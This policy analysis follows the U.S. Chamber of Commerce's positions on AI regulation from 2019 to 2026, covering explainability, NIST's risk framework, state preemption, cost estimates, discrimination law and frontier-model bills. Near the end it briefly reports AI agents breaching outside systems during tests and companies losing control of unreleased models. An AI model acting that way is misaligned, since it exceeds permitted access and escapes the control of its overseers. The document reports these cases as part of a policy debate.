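NIST's draft on explainable AI proposed four principles. A system should give a reason for its output, the reason should be meaningful to its recipient, the reason should accurately reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate within the limits of its knowledge. In the Chamber's filing of 15 October 2020, Bradley (2020) broadly supported all four but thought NIST was wrong to write that the first "obligates" a system to explain itself. Bradley argued that many uses need no explanation and that customers can sometimes decide whether to pay for one, but accepted that an obligation may be appropriate for decisions that significantly affect someone's life, such as whether to hire them.

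The filing also suggests that when explanation conflicts with trade secrets, a company could sometimes disclose information to a few experts or regulators instead of the public. This is more accommodating than the 2019 principle on intellectual property, though Bradley did not say that regulators should be able to demand algorithms or data sets.

Bradley also worried that NIST would hold AI to a standard that people cannot meet, since NIST had found that people explain their own decisions poorly. The worry is reasonable for minor decisions. But a company can still question an employee about a decision, and a person's poor explanation is a weak reason to accept one from a machine that makes thousands of similar decisions a day.

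Some jurisdictions had proposed dividing AI into "high risk" and "low risk" uses. Bradley called this "an overly simplistic approach to governance" that could get in the way of more nuanced methods, but the Chamber recommended the same division eleven months later.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

In July 2021 NIST asked for advice on a planned AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to help organizations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) replied through C_TEC on 15 September. This reply is the clearest documented case of the Chamber relying on the 2019 principles, and three of its footnotes refer to them. The footnotes support a passage on abiding by international standards, another on developing the framework by consensus, and C_TEC's statement that it "strongly supports a risk-based framework as detailed in" the principles.

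However, the principles contain little detail on risk. The sentence after the last of these citations, on weighing the size of consequences and recognizing tradeoffs, comes almost word for word from the Chamber's 2020 comment to OMB. By 2021 the Chamber was citing the principles as authority but taking some of its wording from later filings.

C_TEC recommended a "risk triage" to decide whether a use of AI is low or high risk, since an organization needs different processes for each. It approved of Canada and the European Commission adopting the idea. This is partly consistent with the 2020 filing, because a company may start with two categories and then look more closely within each. But C_TEC also praised triage for helping regulators concentrate their limited resources, which is close to what Bradley had called too simple. The Chamber did not explain the change. The European Commission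 had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and C_TEC liked the proposal's light treatment of low-risk uses "despite other flaws."

The Chamber also changed its tone on explainability, which it had listed among the values of trustworthy AI in 2019 but now grouped with aspirational standards that NIST should not define too early. It warned that detailed disclosures about training data and algorithms could make it easier for attackers to copy a model. It also wanted NIST to acknowledge that some risks cannot be measured, and to suggest reasonable precautions that would not hold back innovation. This partly addresses the problem of unprecedented harms, which the 2019 text had left open, but it limits the precautions before anyone knows how large the harm might be.

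C_TEC also objected that "avoiding risk" is infeasible for any technology. In risk management, the phrase usually means not doing something because the risk is too high, as when a hospital decides not to let a program choose drug doses. That is always feasible, though it may have serious drawbacks.

NIST published the framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, as the Chamber wanted, but a law enacted in January 2021 had already directed NIST to write a voluntary framework. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST kept explainability as a characteristic of trustworthy AI and avoidance as a possible response to risk. It also cautioned that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily low.

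In 2024 NIST added a companion profile for generative AI, which produces text or images. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The guidance is voluntary, but a Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026 gives it some legal effect. Under that law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can have a defense if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable framework.

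## How far do the Chamber's positions since 2022 follow the principles?

In March 2023 a commission set up by the Chamber warned that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy" and could diminish individual rights. *U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls for AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report in the Inquirer, described this as a departure from the lobbying group's usual stance against regulation. The change was smaller than it sounded, and the Chamber's later positions moved further from the 2019 principles, especially on state law and discrimination.

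### The 2023 commission

The Chamber launched the commission in 2022 under two former members of Congress, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Mike Ferguson. Of the other ten commissioners, five worked for companies (including IBM, Salesforce and Bank of America), three worked for think tanks and two were professors. Over a year, the commission heard from more than 87 witnesses at five field hearings in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto, London and Washington, and asked three times for written comments. Ferguson wrote that the commissioners had talked to unions and civil society, though no commissioner came from a union or a consumer group. The process was still more open than in 2019, when the Chamber did not name the companies that helped.

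The commission's findings appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation Report and Recommendations*. The foreword describes the work as building on C_TEC's earlier principles and links to them, but according to a notice on the cover, the report represents only the commission's views. The commission proposed five "pillars" for AI regulation, four of which closely match parts of the 2019 text.

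| Pillar | The commission's advice in 2023 | Closest match in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enforce existing laws and fill the gaps in them | Be mindful of existing rules |
| Neutrality | Regulate what AI is used for, with industry-specific guidance | Focus on use cases and consider a sector-specific approach |
| Proportionality | Take a risk-based approach where there are gaps | Adopt risk-based approaches |
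| Collegiality | Coordinate the work of federal agencies | None |
| Flexibility | Encourage nonbinding codes and best practices | Support voluntary mechanisms and standards |

"Departure" therefore describes the tone better than the content. The Chamber had already accepted in 2019 that some high-risk uses might need rules, and the commission still preferred nonbinding measures where they would work. The commission's reasoning was new, however. In 2019 the Chamber told governments to count the benefits a rule would forfeit. The commission added that having no rules also has drawbacks, because people will not use AI they do not trust. It also addressed military questions that the Chamber had not covered in 2019, such as how to test AI systems for the armed forces.

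The Chamber has since treated the report as its own guide. When Marty Durbin testified for the Chamber before a House subcommittee in June 2026, he cited the commission's work as a "policy roadmap" for AI regulation. *Marty Durbin Written Testimony* (Durbin, 2026) lists principles similar to those of 2019, including risk-based rules, use of existing laws and partnership between government and business, but it puts "national consistency" first.

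### From a complaint to a demand

In 2019 the Chamber complained about a patchwork of state laws, and in 2020 it wanted federal agencies to act against burdensome state laws. By 2025 it wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Richards (2025), then C_TEC's policy director, defended a House proposal for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules, which he thought would give Congress time to write a federal framework. Bradley (2025) called the idea a "national learning period." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also signed a letter supporting the proposal, along with local chambers and groups outside the technology industry, such as the Meat Institute.

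The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, but the Chamber kept asking for preemption. In its *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Chamber told the White House science office in October that it "strongly supports a federal strategy that preempts state laws." The filing names insurance as a field where states might keep their role, an example Bradley had not given in 2020.

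In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against the patchwork of state AI regulations. The Chamber praised the order in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) but wanted Congress to make the policy permanent. In *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026), Bradley welcomed the prospect of avoiding "a 50-state patchwork" after the White House proposed a national framework in March 2026. The Chamber's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* is blunter, calling on Congress to prevent states from "doing Congress's job."

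The Chamber's worry about conflicting rules comes from the 2019 principles, but a moratorium fits them less well, because the Chamber had asked governments to match each rule to the risk of a particular use. A moratorium would have blocked a narrow state rule on hiring software along with a broad rule on all AI. The Chamber answers that states would keep their general laws. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote that states should keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws, and that Congress should act against sweeping laws written for AI.

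The Chamber objects to the content of some state laws as well as their number, but it can be more accepting of similar content in a federal bill. Crenshaw and Richards complained that California would let consumers opt out of important automated functions. Seven months later, Durbin endorsed the SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill, and listed consumers' right to opt out of certain AI-driven decisions as one of its benefits. The two opt-outs may differ in scope. The federal bill would also set a single national standard, which seems to matter more to the Chamber than the opt-out right.

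### What would the state laws cost?

The Chamber supports its case with estimates of job losses, and most of these estimates are based on one study of Colorado's 2024 AI law. The law covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Companies would have had to assess these systems every year, tell people when they used them and let people appeal. Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) estimated in *Unintended Costs* that the law would reduce Colorado's employment by about 40,000 jobs and its economic output by nearly $7 billion in 2030. They wrote the study for the Common Sense Institute, a research group that calls itself a leading voice for free enterprise.

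The researchers assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, including finance, housing and health care, and entered that number into a commercial model of the regional economy. They acknowledged that they had not measured what compliance would cost companies, and said they chose 1% partly because data were scarce and partly to show that even a small burden could do damage. They called the figure highly conservative, but readers cannot tell whether the real burden would be 0.1%, 1% or 2%.

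Their other estimates also depend heavily on such choices. Counting only the extra spending on human resources across the economy, they estimated a loss of 1,480 jobs in 2030. For companies that develop AI, they started from research on venture capital in Europe after its privacy law took effect. They estimated a loss of 328 jobs if growth in venture investment fell by 17%, and 30,359 if growth in the whole technology sector fell by about 40%. They also left out most effects on consumers, such as the benefit to an applicant who successfully appeals a mistaken rejection.

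Crenshaw and Richards extended the study to estimate the effects of a nationwide version of Colorado's law. They calculated that it could eliminate 92,000 jobs by slowing small businesses' investment in AI. Their larger estimate, a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP, is based on a 1% decline in productivity that they say the institute "projects." However, *Unintended Costs* assumes a 1% rise in production costs rather than projecting a decline in productivity. The Chamber's 2026 priorities give a different figure, a quarter of a million jobs, with no source beside it. The priorities also attribute the losses to laws in states like Colorado and California, whereas the November estimates were for Colorado's law applied nationwide.

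These numbers are weak evidence of how much state laws would cost, and they concern a Colorado law that no longer applies. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts how the Justice Department joined a case against the law, a court blocked its enforcement, and Colorado lawmakers moved to replace it with a narrower one.

The Chamber also reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the litigation and compliance costs of conflicting state laws, and that a third would scale back their use of AI if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's. But owners may not know which rules would apply to them. Colorado's original law, for example, exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees from its risk-assessment requirements, according to S&P Global. The Chamber's count of more than 1,100 state bills in 2025 is also hard to interpret, since most bills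 never become law. Young and colleagues cite a count of only four states with some form of broad AI law, although more than 40 had laws on narrower topics such as deepfakes.

The patchwork of state laws is still real. A company that operates nationally must either follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or offer different versions of its product in different states, and both options are harder for a small company to afford than for a large one.

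### The states' objection

In late 2025, attorneys general of both parties from 35 states and the District of Columbia asked Congress not to block state AI laws. They argued mainly that blocking these laws before Congress had set national standards risked "disastrous consequences for our communities," according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*. States had already banned some sexual deepfakes and restricted how insurers use AI to decide health care claims.

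This is a good objection to a moratorium, which would remove state rules years before any federal ones existed. It is weaker against a federal law that replaces state rules with equally strong ones. The Senate's 99–1 vote has the same limitation, because the ban before senators included no federal protections. Some attorneys general do want federal rules, and in September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

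Much of the remaining dispute is over whether a federal law should be a floor, which would let states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would not. A floor would guarantee some protection everywhere, but companies would still have to keep track of fifty legislatures, which is the Chamber's original complaint. A ceiling would solve that problem, but states could not respond to a new harm until Congress did. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that technology companies had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, and that Congress was weighing a floor.

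### Proof of intent

The Chamber also hardened its position on discrimination. In 2020, Bradley asked agencies not to extend the disparate impact standard. In the October 2025 filing, the Chamber asked that discrimination claims involving AI models generally require proof of intent and proof that the model "actually incorporated protected-class information," such as data on race or age.

This time the Chamber gave reasons, arguing that liability should follow culpable conduct and that differences in outcomes can arise from harmless causes or noise in the system. It said companies that feared lawsuits over any disparity might give up accurate and useful models. It also quoted Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had signed the 2024 law while objecting that it regulated results regardless of intent.

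The concern about noise is reasonable for small samples. If a program rejects six of ten older applicants and four of ten younger ones, the gap may be due to chance, but not if the same gap persists over a hundred thousand applicants. The larger gap may still have a legitimate explanation, which the disparate impact standard already lets a company offer as a defense.

The second requirement is harder to defend. A landlord could deliberately use postal codes to keep out tenants of one race without giving the program anyone's race. Read literally, the Chamber's test would protect that landlord.

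The request also conflicts with the Chamber's principles. In 2019 it wanted governments to start from existing law, and in 2026 Durbin still asked for "technology-neutral rules." If legal claims about AI required proof of intent, a landlord who screened tenants with a paper checklist could still be liable under housing law for its effects, while one who gave the same checklist to an AI model would not be.

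### Risk and voluntary standards in practice

The Chamber's federal requests since 2025 mostly keep the 2019 order of applying existing law first and adding narrow rules only to fill gaps. Durbin and the 2026 priorities both cite the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a model. That law made it a crime to distribute sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. It is clearly targeted, but it was an easy case for a narrow rule because the harm was concrete and had already happened to many people.

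Two requests in the October 2025 filing fit the principles less well. In 2019 the Chamber favored sector-specific oversight, but the filing asked that any new rules treat similar AI applications "the same regardless of the industry." The Chamber also asked the White House to dissolve the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made under President Biden and to revise NIST's voluntary risk framework. It was concerned that the commitments' legal status was unclear and that states were citing the framework as a baseline in legislation. Texas's use of NIST's guidance shows how a voluntary standard can gain legal force.

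The filing also shows that the Chamber does not always favor existing law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they reject an applicant, which is difficult with a complex AI model. The Chamber proposed an "explainability safe harbor" that would let lenders use such models under their own internal controls while still meeting the law's transparency requirements, but it did not explain what a rejected applicant would learn.

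The Chamber took more definite positions in response to local bills in New York. In October 2026 it submitted testimony on ten AI proposals before the city council. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) supported efforts to make AI incidents more transparent, provided companies had time to check the facts before reporting. It also supported government emergency planning, and protections for employees and contractors who report genuine public safety concerns in good faith. It accepted that the city could place obligations on "clearly defined high-risk uses."

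Tomkowitz opposed letting private individuals sue, a position the Chamber had taken in privacy law since 2018. He also opposed bounties for whistleblowers, which he thought would encourage speculative lawsuits. He objected to a bill requiring an outside party to validate AI systems before companies could sell or deploy them, which he thought did not separate risky systems from ordinary ones, so a harmless scheduling program might need approval. He wanted the city to limit such obligations to high-risk applications and to replace approval with risk assessments and documentation.

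Limiting the bill to high-risk systems would follow directly from the 2019 principles. Dropping the approval requirement even for those systems is a separate choice. Documentation costs less than approval and does not delay a useful product, but a dangerous flaw may be found only after people have started using the product, or not at all if nobody outside the company checks the documents.

The testimony shows a small change in that Tomkowitz contrasted ordinary business software with "frontier or high-impact AI systems." Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the phrase implies that risk can depend on what a system can do as well as how someone uses it. A year earlier, the Chamber had asked the White House to study foreign rules that single out models by size or computing power, which it thought unfairly affected American companies. Tomkowitz also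 cited New York State's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, as a reason for the council to ask whether the city needed its own bills.

Meanwhile, the Chamber was negotiating the details of Colorado's replacement law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) thanked the state for changes made after an earlier round of comments and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and any duty to comply.

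His most interesting objection was to the draft's presumption about when an AI system had materially influenced a decision. Officials would presume that it had if its output was about the person, the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. If a program recommended rejecting a tenant and a manager who studied the file independently reached the same conclusion, the presumption would still apply. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation and gives companies less reason to pay for careful human review.

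He has a point, but the company could rebut the presumption with evidence of the manager's independent work. The tenant could hardly prove the opposite, because the company holds the records. Without some presumption, a company could have an employee glance at each recommendation and then claim that a human had decided.

Crenshaw also wanted companies to disclose categories of data sources instead of naming each one, and to withhold the final scores their systems produce. He argued that people could use the scores to work out how a model functions and then commit fraud. His position continues the Chamber's 2019 defense of algorithms as intellectual property. It would also make mistakes harder to correct. For example, a tenant who learned only that the landlord had used "public records" would not know which court or database had the wrong information.

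### Binding rules for frontier models

In September 2026, a coalition of 20 organizations asked the Senate for almost the reverse of the Chamber's approach: binding government safety standards for advanced AI, mandatory audits by independent evaluators, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies.

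The coalition argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. Events that month gave the argument some support, as AI companies disclosed new cases of AI agents breaching outside systems during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). However, the companies did disclose these cases, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models without any law requiring it. On 29 September, AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

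Another proposal would give each side part of what it wants. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before introducing it, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report accidents and accept audits by federally licensed organizations, or face penalties of $1 million per violation.

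The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes several objections to the draft bill. NetChoice, a technology trade group, feared that audits would expose trade secrets. Public Citizen doubted that the government would have enough staff to enforce the rules, and the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." The sources consulted show no Chamber position on this draft or on the other federal frontier-model bills of 2026.
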